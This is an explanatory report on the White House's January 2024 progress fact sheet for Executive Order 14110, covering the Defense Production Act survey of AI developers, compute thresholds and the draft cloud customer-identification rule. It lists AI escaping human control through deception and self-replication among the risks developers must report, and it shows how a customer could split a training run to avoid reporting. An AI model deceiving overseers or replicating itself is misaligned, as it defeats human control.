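# The White House fact sheet of January 2024 on the first 90 days of Executive Order 14110

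## What did the White House announce on 29 January 2024?

On 29 January 2024 the White House published a fact sheet on the first 90 days of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It was the first official progress report on the order. Its main claim was that federal agencies had finished every task Biden had set them for that period. Three of those tasks concerned security: making the developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government, drafting a rule on the foreign customers of American cloud companies, and assessing the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as the electric grid. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the order was the administration's main means of governing the technology.

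### The order and its deadlines

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies. A president can use one to tell them how to use powers they already hold, set them priorities and deadlines, and create committees. It cannot make new law or spend money that Congress has not granted, and it can apply to private companies only where an existing statute allows. Biden's order, published as *Executive Order 14110* in the Federal Register (2023), includes these limits in its closing provisions. Agencies had to act within existing law and available funds, and the order gave nobody a right to sue the government for failing to follow it. Its definition of "agency" also excluded independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Biden could only "encourage" to help.

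President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the US Code that CounselStack reproduces. Soon afterwards, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

Biden's stated aim was to capture the benefits of AI while containing its dangers. The order's eight guiding principles cover safety and security, innovation, workers' interests, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad. Because the order is so broad, the fact sheet covers topics as different as serious security risks and school lessons. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted nearly 150 actions for 50 federal bodies in the order.

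Many of the tasks came with a named official and a number of days, counted from the signing on 30 October 2023. The limits ran from 30 days to 540. Ten provisions had a limit of 90 days, which expired on Sunday 28 January 2024. Besides the three security tasks, they covered:

- faster visa processing for AI specialists;
- a pilot of a shared computing service for researchers;
- a meeting of the heads of federal civil rights offices;
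- an AI task force at the health department;
- advice on AI from the Department of Transportation's advisory committees;
- a framework for moving generative AI products up the queue for government cloud-security approval;
- a joint recruitment drive across agencies.

Ten more tasks had been due earlier, at 30, 45 or 60 days. In *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 21 requirements due by the 90th day. It tracks the order line by line and counts the developers' reporting duty as two requirements. The law firm Mintz, in *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024), counted 30 tasks due on 27 April alone.

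### The claim of completion

On the day after the deadline, Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, convened the White House AI Council. Biden had created the council in the order to coordinate the agencies and keep their work on time. Reed chaired it, and its 28 other named members included most of the cabinet, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The fact sheet announced that the council would meet, and a later version of an Associated Press story in Carrier Management (2024) confirmed that it met that Monday to review progress.

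In its central claim, the White House passed on the agencies' accounts of their own work: "Agencies reported that they have completed all of the 90-day actions". It added that they had "advanced other vital directives" with later deadlines, so the document also covers tasks that were not yet due.

The fact sheet has a short introduction, a list of three security items, a list of five innovation items and a table of completed activities. MeriTalk counted 29 actions in all, three of them ahead of schedule and seven without a specific deadline. *White House AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists 21 agencies and groups of agencies with entries in the table. Four of the ten 90-day tasks appear only in the table: the visas, the civil rights meeting, the transport advice and the cloud-security framework.

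The table also includes work by regulators whom Biden could not command. One entry is the FTC's December 2023 proposal to tighten the rules on collecting children's data online. The order only encouraged the FTC to consider using its powers over AI and contains no instruction about children's data, although Mintz treated the proposal as a product of the order. The total of 29 is a looser measure than the claim about 90-day actions because it includes some things that agencies would probably have done anyway.

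### The security tasks

The three security items had quite different practical effects, although the fact sheet described them all in similar terms and in the past tense. Agencies had "used" a legal power, "proposed" a rule and "completed" assessments.

The White House said the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make the companies building the most advanced AI models hand over important information, above all the results of their safety tests. It said these companies "now must share" that information and must also report any computing cluster large enough to train such a system.

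Commerce had proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to alert the government when foreign clients used their machines to train the most powerful models. The White House noted that this requirement would take effect only "if finalized as proposed". A proposed rule is not binding, since the agency must first publish it and take comments, and may then issue a final version. Commerce had still completed its task, because Biden had asked it only to propose regulations within the 90 days.

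The White House reported that nine agencies had completed risk assessments "covering AI's use in every critical infrastructure sector" and had sent them to the Department of Homeland Security. The sectors are the 16 areas, such as energy and finance, that the government treats as vital. The fact sheet names four of the nine agencies (Defense, Transportation, Treasury, and Health and Human Services) and reports none of their findings. It describes the assessments as the basis for further federal action, which fits the order, in which Biden asked for them to be repeated at least once a year. The White House also wrote that they "ensure that the United States is ahead of the curve" in bringing AI safely into systems like the electric grid, which is a lot to claim for a first round of internal assessments.

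If the White House's account was right, then, only the reporting duty had changed what any private company was obliged to do.

### The innovation items

The five items under the heading "Innovating AI for Good" are a looser collection. Four have deadlines of 45, 60, 90 and 150 days, and one has no deadline.

The order did set a 90-day deadline for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared stock of computing power, data, software and AI models for researchers and students. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic research, launched the pilot on 24 January with contributions from 11 federal agencies and more than 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

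The idea predated the order. As Mintz recounted, Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill in June 2020 for a task force to study such a resource, Congress folded the bill into a defense authorization act, and the task force delivered its plan in January 2023. Biden's order added a deadline for a first version. The pilot had four parts: access to resources for AI research, a secure branch under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy for work on privacy and security, a branch for making software tools work together, and outreach to classrooms. Researchers had until 1 March to apply for the first computing time, which included time on the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In May the NSF and the Department of Energy named the first 35 projects, according to Stanford HAI's implementation tracker.

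Biden also gave the health department 90 days to create an AI Task Force. The task force then had 365 days from its creation to write a strategic plan for AI in health and human services, covering topics from drug safety to the financing of care, so most of the White House's description is about what the task force will do. The only finished product it mentions is a set of guiding principles on racial bias in healthcare algorithms, whose publication the task force had coordinated.

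For the AI Talent Surge, a campaign to hire AI specialists into government, officials had 45 days to set up a talent task force and choose priority areas, 60 days to review whether agencies needed more flexible hiring rules, and 90 days to arrange pooled recruitment. The pooled scheme used a single job listing for data scientists to draw candidates for several agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). The White House reported that the Office of Personnel Management had also granted "direct hire" authority, which lets agencies skip parts of the usual competitive process, and that existing schemes such as the US Digital Service were recruiting more AI staff. It did not say how many people had been hired. Three weeks later, Stanford HAI described the full scale of the surge as unknown and marked it as in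 progress.

EducateAI, an initiative to help fund educators who teach about AI from kindergarten to undergraduate level, had no deadline. Biden had told the NSF to prioritize AI education and training within its existing programs, and the agency announced the initiative in a letter on 1 December 2023. The White House gave no funding figure for it.

The remaining item, the NSF's Regional Innovation Engines, was finished ahead of its deadline. The Engines are long-term grants to regional groups of universities, companies and public bodies. Biden's order called for at least one that "prioritizes AI-related work" within 150 days, by 28 March, and the fact sheet repeats the 150-day figure. On 29 January the NSF announced awards to ten teams across 18 states. The fact sheet gives funding for only one of them, the Piedmont Triad Regenerative Medicine Engine, with $15 million committed over two years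 and up to $160 million possible over ten.

It is unclear whether this Engine is the one Biden asked for. Its purpose is to develop clinical therapies, "including by leveraging AI", so AI is one tool among others. Stanford HAI researchers checked the task and accepted it as done, but they identified a different award, the Central Florida Semiconductor Innovation Engine, as the one with a link to AI.

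### First reactions

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had already disclosed much of the security news on Friday 26 January, at an event of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. She described a survey, under the Defense Production Act, that would require companies to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" (a system trained on large amounts of text) and to hand over their safety data for review. She also said the department was starting to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train such models.

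Both remarks were broader than the order. Until Commerce set its own criteria, both schemes generally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, so most new language models would not have been covered. The developers' scheme had a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

Accounts of the speech also differed on how far the administration had got. The Washington Examiner, in *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*, reported that Raimondo was still considering the cloud requirement. The law firm Akin Gump, in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), wrote that the administration was "preparing to use" the Defense Production Act. By Monday the White House was describing its actions in the past tense, while the Associated Press reported that the administration "will start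 implementing" the requirement.

The Associated Press story, Boak's *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (2024), shaped general coverage. It opened with the duty to report safety tests and drew on an interview with Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI. Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and was not trying to "upend the apple cart".

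In his first remark, he promised more than the order contained. Commerce could demand information about a model, but that part of the order set no standard the model had to pass and gave the department no power to block a release. According to the full story, which SecurityWeek ran under much the same headline, companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. Biden had given the government's standards institute until late July to write one.

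Fox News also led with the safety tests. Publications for people who work in or with government led with the deadlines. Government Executive wrongly described the nine risk assessments as covering the agencies' own uses of AI, when Biden had asked about AI in the infrastructure sectors they oversee. Axios (2024) reported, fairly at the time, that agencies were meeting their deadlines but that little was known about the substance of their work.

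Outside comments in that week's news coverage were favorable. Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that works on modernizing government, told Nextgov/FCW, in a story that Government Executive carried, that the executive branch's "proactive, agile response" was noteworthy. Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, which campaigns against bias in AI, argued that existing civil rights, privacy and intellectual property law already applied to the technology. Tom Oliver of GDIT, a large government contractor, applauded the administration for moving quickly. His company had an interest, since he also told MeriTalk that it was helping customers complete their infrastructure risk assessments. None of these stories quoted a developer subject to the new reporting requirement.

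In December, the month before the announcement, Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on technology, said at a hearing that she was "a little skeptical" that agencies would meet the order's deadlines, given their record. Her doubt had some basis, because earlier research at Stanford had found that agencies carried out previous orders on AI inconsistently and disclosed little about it. The White House now said that agencies had met the first large batch of deadlines.

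Meeting the deadlines did not address an earlier objection from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Axios (2023) reported on 13 December that she called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent and concerning, because he was invoking emergency powers to obtain information from AI developers but had not used them to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

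## What did AI developers have to report, and could the government require it?

McMorris Rodgers objected to the reporting duty in section 4.2(a) of the order, which covered AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. Commerce responded by sending out a confidential survey two days before the deadline. It had a fairly strong legal basis for a one-time survey but a weaker one for a permanent reporting system, which it never put into force.

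### What the order demanded

Developers had to report on "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be good at them. His examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model from the definition.

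According to the text in the Federal Register, companies that were developing such models, or showed an intent to, had to inform the government "on an ongoing basis" about:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the file of learned parameters, which is enough to run a copy of the model), and how the company guarded them;
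- the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find dangerous abilities or flaws, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handled the task for the Commerce Department, later added a fourth item covering "other information" about safety, reliability or national security concerns. BIS presented it as part of the order's mandate, but the order does not include it. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost anything related to safety.

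Biden required companies to share test results but not to run tests. Until the government's standards institute, NIST, had written guidance on testing, companies were to report any red-team tests they had conducted on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, described section 4.2 of the order as imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements", but the section required only reporting.

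The duty to report clusters applied to a wider group, since it covered individuals and organizations of every kind. A cloud company or university that trained no large models would still have had to report any large cluster it had, including the cluster's location and computing power.

### The computing thresholds

It is hard to apply a definition based on dangerous abilities to a model that does not exist yet. Biden therefore told Commerce to set measurable technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, these interim thresholds applied:

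| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10²⁶ computational operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ computational operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

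The model thresholds are total numbers of operations and the cluster threshold is a speed in operations per second, so dividing a model threshold by the cluster threshold gives a training time. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum. At 40% utilization, the same run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The smallest reportable cluster could therefore train the smallest reportable general model in about a month.

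A cluster just large enough to be reported would reach the biological threshold of 10²³ operations in 1,000 seconds at its maximum speed, or in about 42 minutes at 40% utilization. A cluster with a thousandth of that speed could reach it in 29 days at the same utilization, and its owner would have had no duty to report the cluster. The government would therefore have depended almost entirely on developers to report their biological models themselves.

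### The survey behind the claim

BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024, the day Raimondo spoke at the Hoover Institution. The bureau gave the date more than seven months later in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), which described a mandatory survey of companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that the White House's January statement about using the Defense Production Act (DPA) appeared to refer to this survey.

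Few companies can have received the government's questions. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It also wrote that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". Biden's order also covered companies that only intended to build such a model, so the answers in January probably had more to do with plans and computing clusters than with finished models above the threshold.

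In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) said that developers had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. It did not say how many companies had answered, who they were or what the department had learned, and BIS had not disclosed these details in September either. This is partly because Section 705 of the DPA bars officials from publishing business information collected under it unless the president determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense. The secrecy was therefore normal for a survey of this kind, but it means that nobody outside government can judge how complete the answers were or whether officials used them.

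Through the survey, the government received companies' accounts of their own tests. Government staff tested models themselves only when developers agreed to it. By October 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, had signed agreements with two leading developers and completed tests of one new model before its release. The agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not provide for publishing the results, and other leading developers had not signed.

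### The quarterly proposal

BIS announced its proposed rule on 9 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. Anyone above the thresholds would have had to email BIS a notice on the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing relevant activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with no further activity to report would have had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

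The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for businesses that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data center. A cluster spread across several sites could then have counted. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

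The proposal is good evidence that the January survey had not created the "ongoing" duty that Biden ordered. It would have required companies that had completed the survey to report only additions and changes since then, a rule for which there would have been little need if the survey had already obliged them to send updates. In its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the survey a "pilot survey". The White House was right that Commerce had used its legal power by the deadline. But its statement that developers "now must share" their results suggested a standing obligation, and on the available evidence Commerce had made only a single demand.

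### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

In section 4.2(a) Biden cited the DPA without naming the provision that allowed Commerce to demand information. BIS later identified it as section 705, which lets the president obtain information from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress specified that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated the power to Commerce, and BIS has long used it to survey industries about matters such as their suppliers, finances and production.

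BIS argued that AI now belonged among those industries. Manufacturers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software already use AI models, so the government needs to know how many companies can build advanced ones and whether to encourage more. It needs test results because the armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. The bureau asked about dangerous abilities because the government must also prepare for hostile states or groups using such models as weapons.

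The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for limited government, rejected this reading. In *Preventing Abuse of the Defense Production Act*, a March 2024 letter to a House subcommittee, Schmidt and Kimbrell argued that the order would bind even developers with no government contracts, and that only Congress could impose oversight on this scale. They quoted a letter in which 20 states, led by Utah's attorney general, argued that the DPA allows the government to promote production, "not to gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies".

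Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised a similar objection with Raimondo at a budget hearing in June, recounted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). He said that Congress had meant the DPA for securing munitions in wartime, and that the developers had "nothing to do with our defense supply chain". Raimondo conceded that AI was "not tanks and missiles" but grouped it with semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones as the technology of the modern world. By the foundation's account, she also suggested that Commerce was relying on the DPA because Congress had given it no new tools. The foundation replied that lacking tools does not create legal authority, and that there was no AI shortage for the DPA to remedy.

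Some of these objections fail on the wording of section 705. It covers any person, including a developer without a defense contract. It authorizes studies of industrial capability without requiring a war or a shortage, and the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and space. The survey was not gatekeeping either, since no company needed permission to train or release a model. Raimondo argued that AI matters to defense, but she would have done better to cite the specific power to conduct industry studies.

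The objection about purpose is harder to dismiss. Buchanan said the aim was safety before release, which is a goal of product regulation, but BIS based its legal case on military supply. That case supports questions about computing capacity more easily than questions about whether a model can replicate itself. A quarterly reporting duty with no end date also looks less like a study than a single survey does. A court might still have accepted the requirement, because the DPA gives the president wide discretion over what information is necessary, but the argument would have been much closer.

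No developer appears to have challenged the survey in court. The foundation sued Commerce and NIST on 10 January 2024, but only for documents, after both agencies missed the deadline for answering its freedom-of-information requests. Its *Complaint* (2024) sought, among other things, records showing what legal authority Commerce had for section 4.2. In an October statement, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called on BIS to withdraw the quarterly reporting proposal, arguing that indefinite reporting would deter innovation and put companies' confidential information at risk.

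The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had the opposite complaint, that the rule required too little. Its comment to BIS, Chaudhry's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (2024), welcomed the rule as a "promising first step". But it argued that developers often report average test results, which can hide the rare results that matter most when a single biological attack could be catastrophic. It urged BIS to require the raw data, including anomalies, along with anonymized profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any financial ties to the developer.

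Chaudhry also thought that quarterly reports were too slow and that companies should have to disclose unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week. Chaudhry wanted employees to have a confidential way to tell BIS if their company's report was misleading, and a national registry of large collections of AI chips so that officials could check what developers told them.

These proposals address a real weakness in the BIS plan, under which the government would have seen only the tests that companies chose to run, largely as the companies described them. But a chip registry and a whistleblower channel are tools for supervising an industry, so adding them would have made it harder to defend the plan as a study of industrial capability.

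### Revocation and the voluntary framework

BIS had not finished its rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as not finalized in November 2024, and no final rule or second survey appears to have followed. The revocation removed Biden's instruction to collect the information but could not repeal section 705, which is part of a statute. But the DPA was due to expire in 2025, as Schmidt and Kimbrell had noted, so any later survey under section 705 would have depended on Congress renewing the act.

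California now requires large developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold to publish safety information, and New York has passed a similar law.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their abilities in cyberattack and defense. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

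Trump had nearly signed an earlier version in May, which had a window of up to 90 days. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House canceled the signing ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against the order overnight.

Biden required developers to give the government information about their models, but not access to the models themselves. Trump invited developers to hand over the models, but this was voluntary. His order cites no specific statute, and according to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without one.

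The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites these events as evidence that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It makes a reasonable case that a developer would now hesitate to refuse the government, but the pressure came from export controls and informal requests, not from any power in the June order.

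Officials finished the framework by early August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others, attended a White House meeting on 4 August, and those present agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), although the order classifies only the assessment process. Democrats were still pressing for the text in early October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). A week later Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), wrote that it remained unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. In November *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story on PBS News, added a concern about independence because the White House had recently asked officials at Commerce's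 AI safety center to report informally to a White House office.

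## What would the draft cloud rule have required?

The survey covered companies that trained large models themselves, while the second security task concerned foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies to train such models. Commerce published its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on the same day as the fact sheet. It would mainly have required every American seller of rented computing to check who its foreign customers were. The White House had mentioned only a much narrower part, the reports on foreign AI training.

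### Two orders in one rule

The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rent servers from American companies, use them to steal data or break into infrastructure, and move to other rented servers before investigators can trace them. Trump told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign account holders. He also allowed the department to restrict accounts linked to a pattern of such attacks. Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it had not proposed a rule when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two years later.

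Biden added two duties. Section 4.2(c) called for reports when a foreign person uses an American cloud service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign companies that resell American cloud capacity.

Commerce based the rule on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American economic sanctions. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad, IEEPA lets him regulate or forbid transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Commerce could use it to impose permanent obligations and to bar customers. Section 705 of the DPA requires neither an emergency nor a foreign interest, but it only lets the government obtain information. The cloud rule therefore had a firmer legal basis than the permanent reporting system for developers. IEEPA's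 foreign-interest requirement also helps explain why the rule didn't cover purely American accounts.

### The Customer Identification Program

Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) means renting processing, storage or networks and running one's own software on them. BIS read the term broadly, to include free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their users), but not domain name registration. Any American company selling or reselling such services would have needed a written Customer Identification Program. BIS refused to exempt small firms, because attackers could use an unregulated provider of any size. It did exclude foreign subsidiaries of American providers.

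A provider would first have had to find out which customers were foreign, by asking all of them and taking reasonable care to check the answers of those who said they were American. The notice is inconsistent about how much data Americans would have had to provide. In its explanation, BIS listed a minimum for all customers: name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the IP addresses from which they used the account. The draft regulation requires the full list only for foreign customers and foreign owners. Since the regulation is the part that would have become law, Americans would probably have faced fewer questions.

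The provider would also have had to identify the beneficial owners of any corporate customer, meaning individuals who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. An American company's account would have come under the rule if the company had even one foreign beneficial owner.

The draft then required the provider to verify the identity of each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner, normally before opening the account. The provider could choose its own methods, with or without documents, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It also needed a written plan for failed checks, setting out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account. It had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

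Every year the provider would have certified to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated the program. In the same filing, it would have listed its foreign resellers and given the number of foreign accounts it could not verify. Foreign resellers would have had to run equivalent programs. If a provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a failure, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

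Under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, so a provider could in theory have owed $200 million over a $100 million contract. A willful violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

*Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, compared these requirements to "know your customer" rules in other industries. Providers could avoid most of them by running an approved program to detect and deter abuse of their services, but no exemption would cover the duty to report AI training.

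The rule also set out how Commerce could use Trump's "special measures", which would bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular country. Commerce would have had to publish its reasons, and providers would then have had 180 days to act. The delay was an odd fit with the rule's purpose, since BIS was worried about attackers who change servers quickly.

### The report on AI training

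A provider would have had to file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. BIS borrowed its definition of knowledge from export control law. The definition includes awareness of a high probability, and the government can infer that awareness when a company has ignored facts or avoided learning them. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, described the definition as including willful blindness.

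The duty to report would also have applied to deals other than cash rentals. In one of the bureau's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The American company must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend the credits on training a covered model. In another example, a model does not meet the criteria when the parties sign, but the provider must report once changes during training give it reason to think that the model will.

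The provider had 15 days to file. The bureau's explanation mentioned only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, but the draft regulation asked for a good deal more:

- the estimated number of computational operations, and the expected start and end dates;
- training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- the policies for storing the model weights and controlling access to them;
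- any security breach in the past four years that exposed weights or source code, or did other serious damage.

The provider would have had to certify that all of this was "true, correct, and complete", although it would have depended on its customer for much of the information.

The draft rule defined a covered model as one that could aid malicious cyber activity and that either met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". The definition set no numerical threshold. The bureau's examples ranged from finding software flaws to spreading disinformation, which almost any capable language model could help with. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, another law firm's briefing, warned that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model.

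BIS left the order's interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations out of the draft regulation and planned to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules. Agencies can usually issue those without asking for comments, so Commerce could have updated the conditions as the technology changed. But companies had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing which models it would cover. BIS also called the conditions "binding", which left them open to legal challenge because courts do not normally treat interpretive rules as having the force of law.

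### A customer's path through the rule

Suppose Commerce had kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a fictional Norwegian company, Brevik AI, wanted to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 chips rented from an American provider. If each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of that speed, the cluster would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the run would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

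Brevik's founder owns 40% of it, and its chief executive owns 2% but runs the company. Both count as beneficial owners, so the provider verifies them both and the company before opening the account. It does not have to verify the other investors, who have no control over the company and each own less than 25%.

The two companies sign a contract on 1 March. The provider knows what the chips are for, so it must report to Commerce by 16 March. If Commerce asks for more information, the provider has 15 days to answer. Brevik starts training on 1 April and finishes in late July. It doesn't need anyone's permission, and the report alone gives Commerce no power to stop the run. If Brevik closes its account at the end of August, the provider must keep Brevik's identity records for another two years.

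If Brevik had bought the same capacity through a German reseller, the reseller would have had until 16 March to tell the American provider. The provider would have had until 31 March to tell Commerce.

A customer that disclosed less would have been harder to detect. A company that rents out bare machines does not normally see what its customers run on them, but it can count chips and hours, and 50,000 chips for four months would be hard to miss. Brevik could have split the work equally among five providers. Each would have supplied 4 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold, and might have had no reason to suspect that the rest of the work was running elsewhere. Such a run would be slower and harder to manage, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The draft had no way to add up a customer's use across providers before anyone filed a report.

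### The cost estimates

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the draft rule would cost American companies between about $277,000 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule, designing a program and educating foreign resellers (one-off) | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
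| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Handling reports from resellers and on AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

The high estimate is about 620 times the low one, mainly because BIS did not know how many companies it would regulate. It counted 25 core providers and, for the high estimate, added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it acknowledged that most of them probably do not sell cloud services.

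The low estimate is not credible. It assumes that 20 providers would each open 100 accounts a year that needed checking, or 2,000 for the whole industry, in a market that BIS described as dominated by four large companies. Both estimates include the time of managers and lawyers but leave out the cost of building secure record systems and the work of checking existing customers. BIS expected a report on a training run to take 20 minutes on average, which seems short for a document that covers four years of security incidents. BIS put no dollar value on the rule's benefits.

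### The objections

Commerce took comments on the combined proposal until 29 April 2024. In the notice, it had already answered many of the likely objections, because companies and others had raised them in 2021.

BIS made several concessions to commenters. It left out foreign subsidiaries after some argued that including them would go beyond Trump's order. Others wanted to match their checks to the risks of their own business, and BIS let each provider design its own program. It also dropped the idea of verifying national identity numbers after hearing that this would be too burdensome.

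Some commenters asked Commerce to make sure the rule was compatible with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that the data it wanted was either not protected by such laws or covered by an exemption, but did not say which data or which exemption. Others feared that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. BIS answered that Commerce would weigh any competitive disadvantage to American providers before using a special measure.

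The most basic objection was that skilled attackers would get past any identity check. BIS recorded it but did not reply directly. The checks would still have made it harder to open accounts in bulk and left investigators with some evidence, but a spy agency with a convincing front company would probably have passed. The objection applies less to the training report, because a training run that needs tens of thousands of chips for months is much harder to hide than a rented server. Nobody commented on the reporting requirement in 2021, because Biden did not order it until two years later.

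### What became of the rule

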